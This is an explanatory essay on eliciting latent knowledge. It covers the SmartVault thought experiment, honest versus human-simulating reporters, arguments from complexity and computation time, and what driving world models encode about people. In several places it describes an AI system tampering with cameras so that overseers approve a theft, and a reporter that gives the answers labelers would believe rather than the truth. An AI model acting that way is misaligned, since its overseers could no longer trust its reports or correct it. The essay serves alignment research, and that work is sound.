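# When a learned world model contains a model of its own human overseers

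## World models, reporters and overseers: the background

A world model, also called a predictor, is a learned system that predicts what will happen next, often given a proposed action. A driving model takes camera footage and a turn of the steering wheel and predicts the next few seconds of road. A language model observes only text and predicts the next stretch of it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for robots and vehicles as a model that takes the history of an agent's interaction with its environment, and optionally a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the parts of the environment that matter for the task may change. The prediction can be a picture, a set of object positions, or an internal code that nobody turns back into a picture.

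People may want to know about things that sensors miss. One remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor's internal state implies. The reporter learns from answers that people provide, so it can score equally well in training by stating what the predictor's state implies or by stating what those people would say. If the predictor already contains what is needed to predict people's judgments, the reporter may be able to use it to give the answers they would give.

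### Planning with a predictor

Engineers mostly build world models to choose actions, as in the robot experiments in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). A network of about 300 million parameters learned how the camera's view changes when a robot arm moves from roughly 62 hours of unlabeled video of the arm. To set a task, the researchers supplied a picture of the desired result. A planning program then drew random sequences of actions, ran each one through the network, and measured how far the predicted end state was from the goal picture in the network's internal code. It kept the closest sequences, drew new ones near them, and repeated this several times. The arm carried out only the first action of the best sequence, and then the program searched again from a new camera image. In reaching tests in two laboratories absent from the training video, the arm ended within 4 cm of its target.

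The planner can work without anyone understanding the action sequence it selects. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such methods need only a reliable ranking of the candidate outcomes. But the planner ranks predicted observations, or codes computed from them, so an action that would make the camera image match the goal without achieving the goal gets the same high rank as one that achieves it.

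### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment on this gap in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, and most later discussion of the problem goes back to it. They imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actuator movements, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge from the predicted videos whether the result is good. Another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead to videos this model rates highly.

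A person can follow some action sequences, but many are too complex. One of those might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever is in the room. The predicted video would look perfect, so the judges would approve the sequence and the system would carry it out.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any fixed set of sensors, and that owners who must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system are already in a bad position. They would rather find out from the predictor whether the diamond is safe. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after some strange sequence of movements, the predictor must in some way have represented what those movements do, including the swap or the tampering. It "knows" about the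 theft in the sense that this information is in its internal state and its prediction depends on it, though it outputs only a video.

Real robots, like the fictional vault, have cameras that can miss decisive facts. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety program meant to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The program used a world model and a classifier trained on labeled examples to detect danger from the model's internal state. It failed to prevent burning in 85% of trials with an ordinary color camera, but lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when an infrared camera was added.

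Unlike the predictor in the diamond example, the color-only model in the wax example largely lacked the fact in question. By the researchers' estimate (a lower bound), the color image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, compared with 80% for the infrared image. Even an honest reporter cannot extract a temperature that the predictor never encoded. In the SmartVault problem, the predictor does encode the fact, but people still cannot get at it.

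### Training a reporter on cases people can judge

In the first proposal Christiano and colleagues examine, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation that works out what is going on, but it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of producing a video.

An overseer is anyone whose judgment people use to label, score or approve an AI system's outputs. A labeler is an overseer who supplies the answers used to train a reporter. In the SmartVault, labelers base their answers on the opening footage, the actions and the resulting video. Labelers would often be wrong about the most sophisticated plans, so the designers leave those out and let a weak AI operate the vault, because people can follow its actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only so crudely that every labeler notices. The designers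 hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly on these easy cases will also answer correctly on hard ones.

Designers could add cases of successful deception, with the right answers attached, only if they had some way to get those answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), a set of test problems built around the same worry, excludes such cases from its trusted data partly for this reason. The right answers would have to come from a further measurement, such as a person inspecting the case, and the interesting methods are those that still work when that measurement can be fooled as well.

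Researchers have built working systems similar to the reporter. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier on images labeled safe or unsafe to detect failure from a world model's internal state. They used it to override a robot's actions before the robot could, for instance, spill a bag of sweets, and report 63.6% fewer safety failures than with the robot's original controller. Their classifier answers only one question, while a reporter would answer many. It also deals with failures that anyone can see on camera once they have happened, so the labels are almost always correct, whereas in the SmartVault example a label can be wrong.

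### The direct translator and the human simulator

To describe precisely what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the labeler reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The two networks can have different variables. The predictor's network might record what occupies each point in space, while the labeler's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

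The direct translator is the reporter people want. It converts the predictor's variables into the labeler's (here, by finding the point the diamond occupies and checking which description covers it) and answers from the result. The human simulator takes from the predictor's state only what a labeler would see, works out what the labeler would conclude from it, and gives that as its answer.

Training cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Let *o* be the material a labeler looks at, *s* the predictor's internal state, and *H(q, o)* the labeler's answer to question *q*, which is used as the training label. The human simulator outputs *H(q, o)*, and the direct translator outputs *T(q, s)*, an answer translated from *s*. The designers have chosen cases that labelers judge correctly, so *T(q, s)* equals *H(q, o)* on all of them as long as the predictor is right about those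 cases too. Both reporters then have the same training loss, the number that training reduces. A single labeling mistake would give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, because the human simulator would reproduce the mistake while the direct translator would give the correct answer, which doesn't match the label.

The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

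| What happens | In training? | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | Yes | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Thief takes it; crude tampering that labelers notice | Yes | An obvious fake | No | No |
| Thief takes it; tampering that labelers cannot detect | No | Diamond | No | **Yes** |

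The untouched diamond and the undetectable theft produce the same video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions, uses such a pair of worlds to distinguish the reporters. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because it works only from the observations. A search procedure that relies on a human simulator therefore still gives a high score to any plan that fools people.

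Researchers earlier called the direct translator the "intended policy" and used "instrumental policy" for any reporter that answers well only because good answers get a low loss. When a low loss means agreeing with a labeler, the instrumental policy is the human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the newer names to introduce the problem. Other recent work makes the distinction differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable agent that accurately reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. The predictor design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds the same distinction into the form of the question, with one syntax for asking whether something is true and another for asking what a person would say about it.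 The paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved.

### Equal loss, and looking inside

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one training produces. This is usually called inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Training "prefers" one of two solutions with equal loss if it tends to arrive at that one.

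In simple settings, mathematicians can prove which solution training will find. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes linear regression with at least as many adjustable weights as data points. Many settings of the weights can then fit the data perfectly, and the standard training method provably finds the one with the smallest overall size. People often assume that training large neural networks similarly favors simple models. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity with good performance on new cases, and that which model counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. So even a dependable preference for simple reporters would not guarantee honest ones, and the human simulator may well be easier to learn than the honest reporter when the predictor already models labelers.

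Researchers can also examine a network's internals, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The simplest kind, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An accurate probe shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A complicated probe is even weaker evidence because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, it may be computing the fact itself from other signals. These limits apply to any search for an overseer model, meaning whatever inside a world model lets it predict an overseer's judgments. If a probe recovers a labeler's opinion from the activations, it may have found an overseer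 model in the network, or the probe may itself have become a small overseer model.

### Four levels of representing people

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts video of a room, a task that doesn't obviously require predicting what a labeler in an office would write about the video. Other world models are constantly shown people, or learn only from what people have written. "Contains a model of humans" could therefore mean several things, and it helps to separate four levels.

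1. **People as moving bodies.** The model predicts where a person will be in two seconds, much as it would for a bicycle. A vault predictor at this level can forecast a guard's path across the room.
2. **People as agents who see and believe things.** The model's predictions depend on what a person has noticed. It forecasts that the guard will walk on past the pedestal, because the guard has seen a fake and takes it for the diamond.
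3. **People as speakers who make judgments.** The model predicts what someone would say if asked. Shown the doctored video and the question about the diamond, it predicts the answer "yes".
4. **People as the particular labelers or graders of this system.** The model predicts how the people who label its own training data would answer, with their instructions, their blind spots and the amount of time they spend on each clip. In reinforcement learning the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, may be partly or wholly automated.

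A model doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. One trained only on text could predict judgments well while modeling poorly how a body crosses a room.

Only models of speakers and of particular labelers directly predict labels. A pedestrian forecaster, however accurate, contains nothing a reporter could reuse to imitate a labeler's answer. A model that tracks beliefs is closer, since someone who believes the diamond is on the pedestal will usually say so. But a reporter would still have to learn the step from belief to answer and apply it to a labeler who doesn't appear in the scene. The following sections examine which existing world models reach which level and what difference that makes to a reporter.

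## Theory: when an overseer model makes copying the labeler cheap

A direct translator and a human simulator can fit the labels equally well, so designers might try to favor the translator by penalizing complexity. They would add a term to the training loss that grows with the reporter's size, such as the sum of its squared weights. Christiano and colleagues start from the intuition that such a penalty favors honesty, because a direct translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, including the concepts, the connections between them, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video.

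Earlier in 2021, Christiano, writing alone, had argued the reverse. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already has to predict what they do and say. To copy labelers, a reporter then only has to point to the part of the predictor that determines which answer will end up in the training set. An honest reporter still needs a large set of rules to translate the predictor's internal state into words.

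The two arguments assume different predictors. If the predictor contains no overseer model, the human simulator has to include its own, and the complexity penalty applies to that whole model. The penalty applies only to the pointer if the predictor already contains an overseer model. Christiano and colleagues say in an appendix that a reporter trained jointly with a predictor will almost inevitably reuse its knowledge of people. They still built their main argument around a reporter that models people unaided, because a fix that only blocks reuse would not affect that reporter, and because the argument then covers predictors in any domain. Their choice of which problem to attack first gives no reason to think reuse is unlikely.

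### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a model. A learner with a simplicity prior halves a model's initial probability for each extra bit. As an example, Christiano supposed a world model of a trillion bits, a translator of 10,000 bits and a simulator of 1,000 bits. The honest system consists of the world model and the translator, and the copying system consists of the world model and the simulator. The copying system is therefore 9,000 bits shorter. That is less than a hundred-millionth of either system's length, but because both include the same world model, only the difference affects their relative probability. An ideal learner of this kind would favor copying by odds of 2^9,000 to 1.

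Those figures assume that the predictor already models the labeler completely. To cover other cases, let *N* be the length of the world model and *t* the length of the translator. Let *a* be the bits needed to aim a labeler model at the right input and read off its answer, and *m* the bits of the labeler model that the predictor lacks, so that the reporter must supply them. The totals are:

- direct translator: *N + t*
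- human simulator: *N + a + m*

The simulator is shorter whenever *m* is less than *t − a*. With Christiano's figures, the break-even point is 9,000 missing bits.

Suppose a complete labeler model takes 50,000 bits. This figure and the shares in the table are illustrative. Only the 10,000 and 1,000 figures come from Christiano.

| Share of the labeler model already in the predictor | Missing bits (*m*) | Simulator (*a + m*) | Translator (*t*) | Shorter reporter |
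|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Simulator, by 9,000 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | Simulator, by 4,000 |
| 82% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 50% | 25,000 | 26,000 | 10,000 | Translator, by 16,000 |
| None | 50,000 | 51,000 | 10,000 | Translator, by 41,000 |

In the last row, the 1,000 bits pay for feeding the predicted video into a labeler model that the reporter has built itself.

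So a partial overseer model can be enough to make the copying reporter shorter than the honest one, but a half-complete model isn't enough here. The table's results also depend heavily on the translator's length. If the translator took fewer than 1,000 bits, the honest reporter would be shorter even than a copying reporter that only had to point to a complete labeler model. If it took more than 51,000, the copying reporter would be shorter even if it had to build its labeler model from nothing. The overseer model changes which reporter is shorter only between those two values, and much of the disagreement about honest reporters is about where real systems fall.

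### Aiming a stored model

Christiano's estimate of 1,000 bits rests on the assumption that the pointer is easy to specify. Whether it is depends on what the predictor uses its human model for. For example, a predictor of vault video might model a guard in the room. That model takes in what the guard can see from where he stands and produces his next movement. The reporter, however, needs a model of a person in an office who watches the finished video, hears a question about the diamond and answers it. To get that from the guard model, the reporter must replace the guard's view with the video, supply the question, and find the answer somewhere in a computation that normally produces a movement.

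All of that adds to *a*. If aiming took 4,000 bits instead of 1,000, the break-even point would fall from 9,000 missing bits to 6,000. If it took more than 10,000, copying would have no advantage, even with a perfect model of the guard's mind.

Aiming the predictor at the labeler's answers is much easier when it already forecasts answers to questions. A model trained on text containing questions and people's replies can already take a question as input and output a reply. It may still have to learn to reply as the labelers would, since they have instructions and habits that the average writer lacks.

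Designers can also make the labeling process more complicated. Christiano considered labelers who consult recordings, other people's answers and AI assistants before they decide. An AI system can't easily simulate another system as large as itself, so copying this whole process might take more bits than copying one person's quick judgment. Christiano's figure was 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the simple pointer and 10,000 for the translator.

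### The translator may use the same knowledge

A predictor that models people who talk must contain a lot of information about what their words mean. The honest reporter might use that information too, rather than having to build its whole dictionary from scratch, as we have assumed so far.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) examined this possibility in a model that derives statements about the world in an internal language. The honest reporter translates a question into that language, finds the relevant statement and translates it back into words. The copying reporter treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a derived statement of the form "the human gives this answer to this string", so it never has to work out what the question means. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the honest reporter would offset its extra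 complexity by reusing knowledge of language stored in the human model. In Christiano's figures, it would have to save 9,000 of its 10,000 bits this way just to tie with the copying reporter.

Hubinger also gave two cases in which the savings fail. In the first, the predictor might represent a person as a mass of neurons. A copying reporter can still run the neurons forward to get an answer, but an honest reporter has no convenient place to look up what "diamond" means. In the second, the predictor might represent how people reason in words, with their biases built into the procedure. The simplest way to reuse that procedure also reuses its mistakes, so the supposedly honest reporter answers much as a human simulator would.

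How the predictor represents people therefore matters, as well as how accurately it predicts them. Two predictors could forecast a labeler's answers equally well, but only one might help an honest reporter. Christiano's proposal to train an honest output and a copying output together, described in a later section, is meant to make that help dependable.

### Copying without a stored person

Above the upper limit, copying the labeler is favored even if the predictor has never modeled a person. The usual reason would be an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor represents the world using different concepts than people do. For example, a person might think of solid objects where the predictor tracks small parts that join and separate, or the predictor might classify plants without a category for "tree".

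Christiano set the problem out formally. A person has a set of possible histories *h* of the world, a probability for each, and a rule for what the camera would record in each. The predictor has its own set of histories *s*, with its own probabilities and its own rule for the same camera. *Answer(q, …)* reads off the answer to question *q* from a probability distribution over the person's histories. Given an observation *o*, such as a video, the two reporters compute:

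- *HumanAnswer(q, o) = Answer(q, P_human(h | o))*
- *IntendedAnswer(q, o) = Answer(q, c(P_AI(s | o)))*

*HumanAnswer* is the human simulator, which gives the answers a person would give if they reasoned from the video without error. *IntendedAnswer* is the direct translator, which uses the map *c* to translate the predictor's concepts into the person's.

If a hacked camera shows a safe diamond, *c* maps that history to its counterpart in the person's model, since people understand what a hacked camera is. *HumanAnswer* depends only on the video, so it returns "safe".

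Both reporters need *Answer*. *HumanAnswer* also needs the person's world model, while *IntendedAnswer* also needs *c*. Christiano thinks *c* might be longer than the world model because people arrive at their world model by something like a search for simple accounts that predict what they see, so it may be close to the shortest such account. No similar process keeps *c* short. Together with the predictor, *c* nearly determines the person's world model, so it is in effect another way of writing that model down, possibly an inefficient one. The person's world model must also agree with the predictor's about ordinary observations, which could shorten *HumanAnswer* further.

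Christiano called this argument shaky and thought that *c* might be simple. It would be simple if the predictor's concepts were close to human ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) accordingly lists arbitrarily severe ontology mismatch among the features that make the problem look hardest.

Christiano and colleagues add that building a bigger predictor can keep making the translator more complex but not the simulator, whose complexity depends on the size of the human's model. They imagine a reporter that must count the people in a room using a predictor that works in terms of physics. The conversion is fairly short if the predictor represents solid bodies, and gets progressively longer if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. Training a separate reporter for each question helps at first, because each one needs only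 a few concepts, but with a large enough predictor, translating even a single concept can take more bits than the human's whole model.

The worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as a kind that has size 5 and moves diagonally at speed 1. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The people's description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the list of patterns becomes longer than the people's entire model of their world.

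In the earlier arithmetic, lengthening the translator from 10,000 to 60,000 bits moves the break-even point to 59,000 missing bits, more than the whole labeler model contains. Even if every trace of people were hidden from the predictor, the honest reporter would still be more complex than one that copies the labeler. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and can't grow forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about concepts that don't fit into a tidy hierarchy with human ones, and think it's plausible that translating what happens inside existing networks is already complex.

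### Letting the dictionary pay for itself

Another way to favor the translator is to count its bits only once. A dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones also describes the predictor to someone who already knows the human concepts. If a 10,000-bit translator let us shorten the description of the predictor by 9,500 bits, it would add a net 500 bits, half as many as Christiano's simulator. (The 9,500 is again only illustrative.) Christiano and colleagues proposed a penalty along these lines, which favors reporters that work with few different predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, so it reveals little about the one it is attached to.

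The method fails if the predictor is very large but simple to describe. For example, a model of physics may apply the same short laws to every atom, so its description is already short and the dictionary can hardly shorten it further.

A predictor of a world with people in it has to specify what people are like, so it may not be that simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make the overseer model help honesty. A human simulator also describes how people answer questions, so it shortens the human part of the predictor just as much as a direct translator does, and it takes fewer bits to specify. Any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor. They don't regard the question as completely settled.

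### Computation time

A short program can take a long time to run, so designers could penalize computation instead of length. The predictor has already inferred what happened in the vault, so the direct translator can look up the result. The human simulator starts again from the video and has to infer what a person would conclude.

Here a stored overseer model helps copying less than it did before. The reporter no longer needs the bits to describe a labeler, but it still has to run the labeler model on each new video. The simulator can skip that computation too only if the predictor has already computed the labeler's reaction, perhaps because the labeler's written answer is part of what it must forecast.

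How much inference the simulator needs depends on the training data. Suppose one person secretly operates the vault and then labels what happened, while others see only the video. There may be a hundred software flaws that a person could exploit to hack the camera. If the operator uses flaw 9 and an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observer concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer then gets the label wrong. A stronger simulator can get it right by searching through every flaw a human could think of, but the search makes it slower. It still fails on attacks that rely on physics no human understands, and the training data contains no such attacks.

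The speed penalty could favor the translator, and Christiano and colleagues found it more hopeful than the complexity penalty, but it still has a counterexample. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, even a fast operation on each one adds up, so translation can be slow too. If the training cases need only modest human inference, the simulator may be faster. Harder cases don't always help, because some are too hard for both reporters. For example, neither can recover a message from strong encryption. The designers would need cases that are hard for a person to infer from the video but easy for a reporter with access to the predictor's inferences. Christiano and colleagues could neither construct such a data set nor rule one out.

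They also tried to increase the computation the human simulator needs by comparing its answers across many inputs. Suppose an innocuous-looking action makes the diamond appear safe half the time, nearly always because it helps to corrupt the camera. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stopped the thief, and treats the two events as independent. The human simulator answers as a person unaware of the corruption would. Such a person would notice that the diamond looks safe surprisingly often and consider both explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports 25% for each but only 0.5% for both together. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. People could look for such odd patterns and penalize them.

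But a bad reporter could disguise the pattern if it could predict where human expectations go wrong. It might learn to do this with little computation from an intermediate model twice the size of the human's, even if the full predictor were a trillion times the size of the human's. Christiano and colleagues say this reply is far from conclusive.

### When the belief is settled before the fact

The predictor works out many things before it produces a video, and the human simulator seems to need the finished video. This suggests penalizing a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the parts of the predictor it reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait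 until the predictor has reached the rip, because the rip affects what a person watching the whole video would believe.

The predictor can also determine what the labeler will believe before it determines what happened to the diamond. A very competent thief might tamper with the camera first, and take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it is already certain that no labeler will believe the diamond was stolen, though whether the thief takes it may still be undecided.

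A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to stop when it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or a human will believe that it is. This condition is never harder to satisfy than the honest one and is sometimes satisfied sooner, so the reporter can save computation. In the tampering case, it immediately answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues note that training can produce this reporter if the shortcut saves time on even some training cases.

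The shortcut requires predicting early on what a person will believe. A predictor that already tracks what people in a scene have noticed and will conclude can nearly do this. A penalty designed to make the simulator wait for the video could therefore push the reporter toward the overseer model instead.

### Predictable mistakes in the labels

All these comparisons assume that both reporters fit the labels perfectly. When labelers make mistakes that the human simulator can predict, it fits the labels better than the other reporter does, and with enough data this advantage outweighs any difference in regularization penalty.

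In the table row where the predictor holds half a labeler model, the translator is 16,000 bits shorter than the simulator. If, again for illustration, each predictable mistake in the labels takes 10 more bits to encode with the translator than with the simulator, 1,600 such mistakes cancel the translator's advantage. That is an error rate of 0.16% in a data set of a million labels. At the same error rate, a larger data set favors the simulator, because the number of mistakes grows while the lengths of the two reporters stay the same.

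Random slips matter much less, since the simulator can't predict them either. Christiano gave the example of a labeler who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind another. If the predictor doesn't represent the hidden chair, the honest reporter gives the same wrong count as the labeler and isn't penalized. If the predictor represents the chair but can't model why a person would overlook it, the simulator can't reproduce the error. The simulator has an advantage only when the predictor can infer both the truth and the labeler's mistake. A better overseer model thus favors copying because it makes the simulator easier to implement and makes more of the labelers' mistakes predictable.

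Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed the same problem earlier and put label errors near its center, at least for very capable systems. Christiano and colleagues see more ways around these errors. One is to penalize the reporter's answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better, rather than whenever it differs from the label. This allows harmless differences in wording and emphasis, but it works poorly for probabilities. If the diamond does stay put, it is unclear whether "10% likely to stay" was an unambiguously worse forecast than "90% likely." Designers could also have an AI critic point out how a confident labeler might be wrong, or discard the few labels that have an unusual influence on what the reporter learns.

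If the reporter trained on a billion labels and no errors could be tolerated, labelers would have to keep their error rate to about one in a billion. If it learned from only 10,000 labels, the rate would have to be well below one in 10,000, which is far easier to reach. The obvious way to learn from so few labels is to let the reporter share parts of the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues warn that this may also favor copying the labeler, because the shared parts include the overseer model. A separate section describes later experiments that test how readily trained models copy their labelers' errors.

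### Why honest answers might be simpler

Many people who work on machine learning expect training to produce the honest reporter anyway. Christiano reported in 2021, after about seven years of conversations about AI alignment, that a large fraction of the optimists he met were counting on honesty on easy questions to generalize to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues find the idea plausible at first sight. The predictor has to understand the situation to predict it, and reporting that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions about it.

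The optimists expect the translator to take very few bits to specify, perhaps fewer than a pointer to the labeler. Some evidence about language models favors this view. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and that these estimates improved with scale. It also cites 2022 work by Burns and colleagues, who recovered information related to truth from a weighted sum of a network's activations, without using labels for what was true.

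If a weighted sum is enough to read off the truth, Christiano's figure of 10,000 bits looks too high. A pointer to "what the labeler will say" might also be a weighted sum over the same activations, and would then need just as many weights, so the tenfold difference between translator and simulator would disappear. But the evidence doesn't show that honesty takes fewer bits than copying. A sum that tracks truth on questions people can answer may be tracking what people believe. Christiano and colleagues raise that worry even for the easiest case, where a single artificial neuron seems to represent whether the diamond is there. The evidence also comes from models trained on human text, whose concepts should be unusually close to human ones. A predictor trained only on sensor data might need a much longer dictionary to translate its concepts into ours.

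*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes a newer optimistic argument that relies on separating facts from claims from the start. It proposes marking most ordinary text as a record that someone claimed something, and reserving factual syntax for direct measurements, executed computations, proved statements and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. The predictor can then model people in any amount of detail. Copying the labeler no longer counts as a good answer to a factual question, provided that the factual syntax keeps its meaning on questions nobody has measured. According to the paper, the wider pattern of evidence has to anchor that meaning. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the marking process.

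Its formal result concerns a related danger, predictors that cause harm when people use them. The proof assumes that such predictors are rare among all those training could produce, since they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Christiano's bit count gives some reason for caution about extending that reasoning to human simulators. The short rule "answer as a person would" produces coordinated errors across many questions, and a learner that favors short descriptions could find it easily if the overseer model is already there. The proof also assumes that training doesn't systematically drive toward the dangerous predictors, but whether training drives toward human simulators is the point in dispute.

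### From the shortest reporter to the trained one

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The proof covers systems that perform optimally, by the measure used in training, under every possible change in their circumstances. An honest system and one that simulates the evaluation can both meet that standard, because the feedback can't depend directly on facts the developers don't observe. The paper's example is a weather reporter whose developers measure temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. They can check its answers about wind, but they can score its answers about sunshine only against their own inferences.

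The theorem establishes that training *may* produce a simulator of the evaluation, but not how often it will. The arguments about complexity are attempts to explain what determines whether it does. But they compare finished reporters, while gradient descent has to reach a reporter through many small changes to a network's weights. Nobody has proved that gradient descent arrives at the reporter with the shortest description.

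Hubinger illustrates how much the argument depends on the measure of simplicity. If complexity is the sum of the squared weights, a network can lower it by spreading a computation evenly over all its parameters. Under a different measure of the weights' size, spreading the computation has no such benefit, and one of the objections to Christiano's two-output proposal no longer applies. Hubinger didn't think either measure captured what real networks favor. Even a pointer of only 1,000 bits may also be hard to learn if the reporter can't easily access the part of the network that contains the labeler model.

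Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever training produces, so they reject a training strategy if they can describe one possible predictor that defeats it, however unlikely. The example of the thief who tampers first is therefore enough to reject the penalty on late computation, but an engineer can learn little from it about how often a real reporter would learn the shortcut.

Most of the reasoning also assumes that training continues until both reporters fit the data perfectly. Hubinger makes this assumption to keep the analysis manageable and calls it somewhat questionable. If engineers stop sooner, training can select a reporter that improves quickly over one that would eventually have been shorter. An overseer model could help a copying reporter improve quickly, since much of the machinery for predicting labels would exist before the reporter's training began. An honest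 reporter could benefit in the same way if the predictor's concepts already matched human ones.

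## What driving and robotics world models encode about people

A reporter can easily learn to imitate a labeler if the predictor's overseer model already contains most of what the reporter needs to do so. Driving models train on footage of streets full of people, who are not the people who will later grade the clips. How much a driving model must represent about either group depends on its training loss.

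### What the loss requires

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the British company Wayve trained on about 25 million two-second driving clips from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. An encoder compresses 24 frames from one camera into a code made up of three grids of 14 by 30 cells, with 64 numbers in each cell. Training mixes random noise into the codes of future frames. A network with 8.4 billion parameters learns to predict the difference between the true codes and the noise, with squared error as the loss. The true codes can be recovered from this prediction. The network can also receive the car's speed and steering, and boxes giving the position, size, orientation and category of other road users. Training hides each of these inputs most of the time, so the network must often infer where people are and which way they face.

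The loss has no term for people. A pedestrian affects it only through the cells she occupies, and predicting those cells requires her position, size, gait and likely path. Whether she has noticed the car matters if it changes what she does before the clip ends. For example, she waits at the curb if she has seen it but may step out if she is reading her phone. The visible signs that she has noticed are faint, though. If a camera's 960 pixels spanned 60 degrees, the head of someone 20 meters away would be about eight pixels wide, and one cell of GAIA-2's code covers 32 by 32 pixels. The compressed code might preserve the direction of her head, but probably not of her eyes.

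An annotator's later opinion doesn't enter the loss. If one annotator marks a recorded clip "dangerous" and another marks it "fine", the frames the network had to predict are the same, so predicting the label would not have lowered its error.

### Bodies and paths

Developers mostly test whether people and vehicles appear in the right place. Russell and colleagues specify boxes for road users, generate a video, use a segmentation program to find the matching pixels, and measure how much the boxes and pixels overlap. The overlap improved during training.

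In one example, the car is forced to steer into oncoming traffic, and an oncoming vehicle in the generated video swerves out of the way. The network may represent the other driver as having seen the danger, or it may have learned only that vehicles on a collision course tend to swerve. A single selected clip can't distinguish between these possibilities.

James (2025) reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve's next model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much pre-training data as its predecessor. Wayve uses it to test driving software and says the simulated results closely mirror real ones. Those results measure how the software performs, so they are only indirect evidence of how well GAIA-3 models pedestrians. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained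 on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's engineers can set the behavior of other road users or describe a scene in words, and one demonstration shows a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The announcement includes examples but no measurements.

*PV-WM* (Chi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) models pedestrians' bodies in more detail. It works on the tracks of people and vehicles instead of on video. From two seconds of movement, it predicts the next second of each pedestrian's path and 15 joint positions, as well as the motion of nearby vehicles. Across 824 driving scenes from Waymo's public data, its error was 5.2% lower for paths and 7.6% lower for joints than that of a system assembled from separate specialist models. The researchers also altered the predicted poses that the model feeds back into its next step. Later predictions depended on what the poses were, their order and whose they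 were, so the model uses posture to forecast movement.

The model has no variable for gaze or awareness. In the version the researchers adopted, the part that moves the pedestrians doesn't receive information about the vehicles. Over a single second, a pedestrian's speed and posture may predict her movement so well that knowing whether she is aware of a car adds little. Her awareness would presumably matter more over ten seconds, when she has time to stop or turn back.

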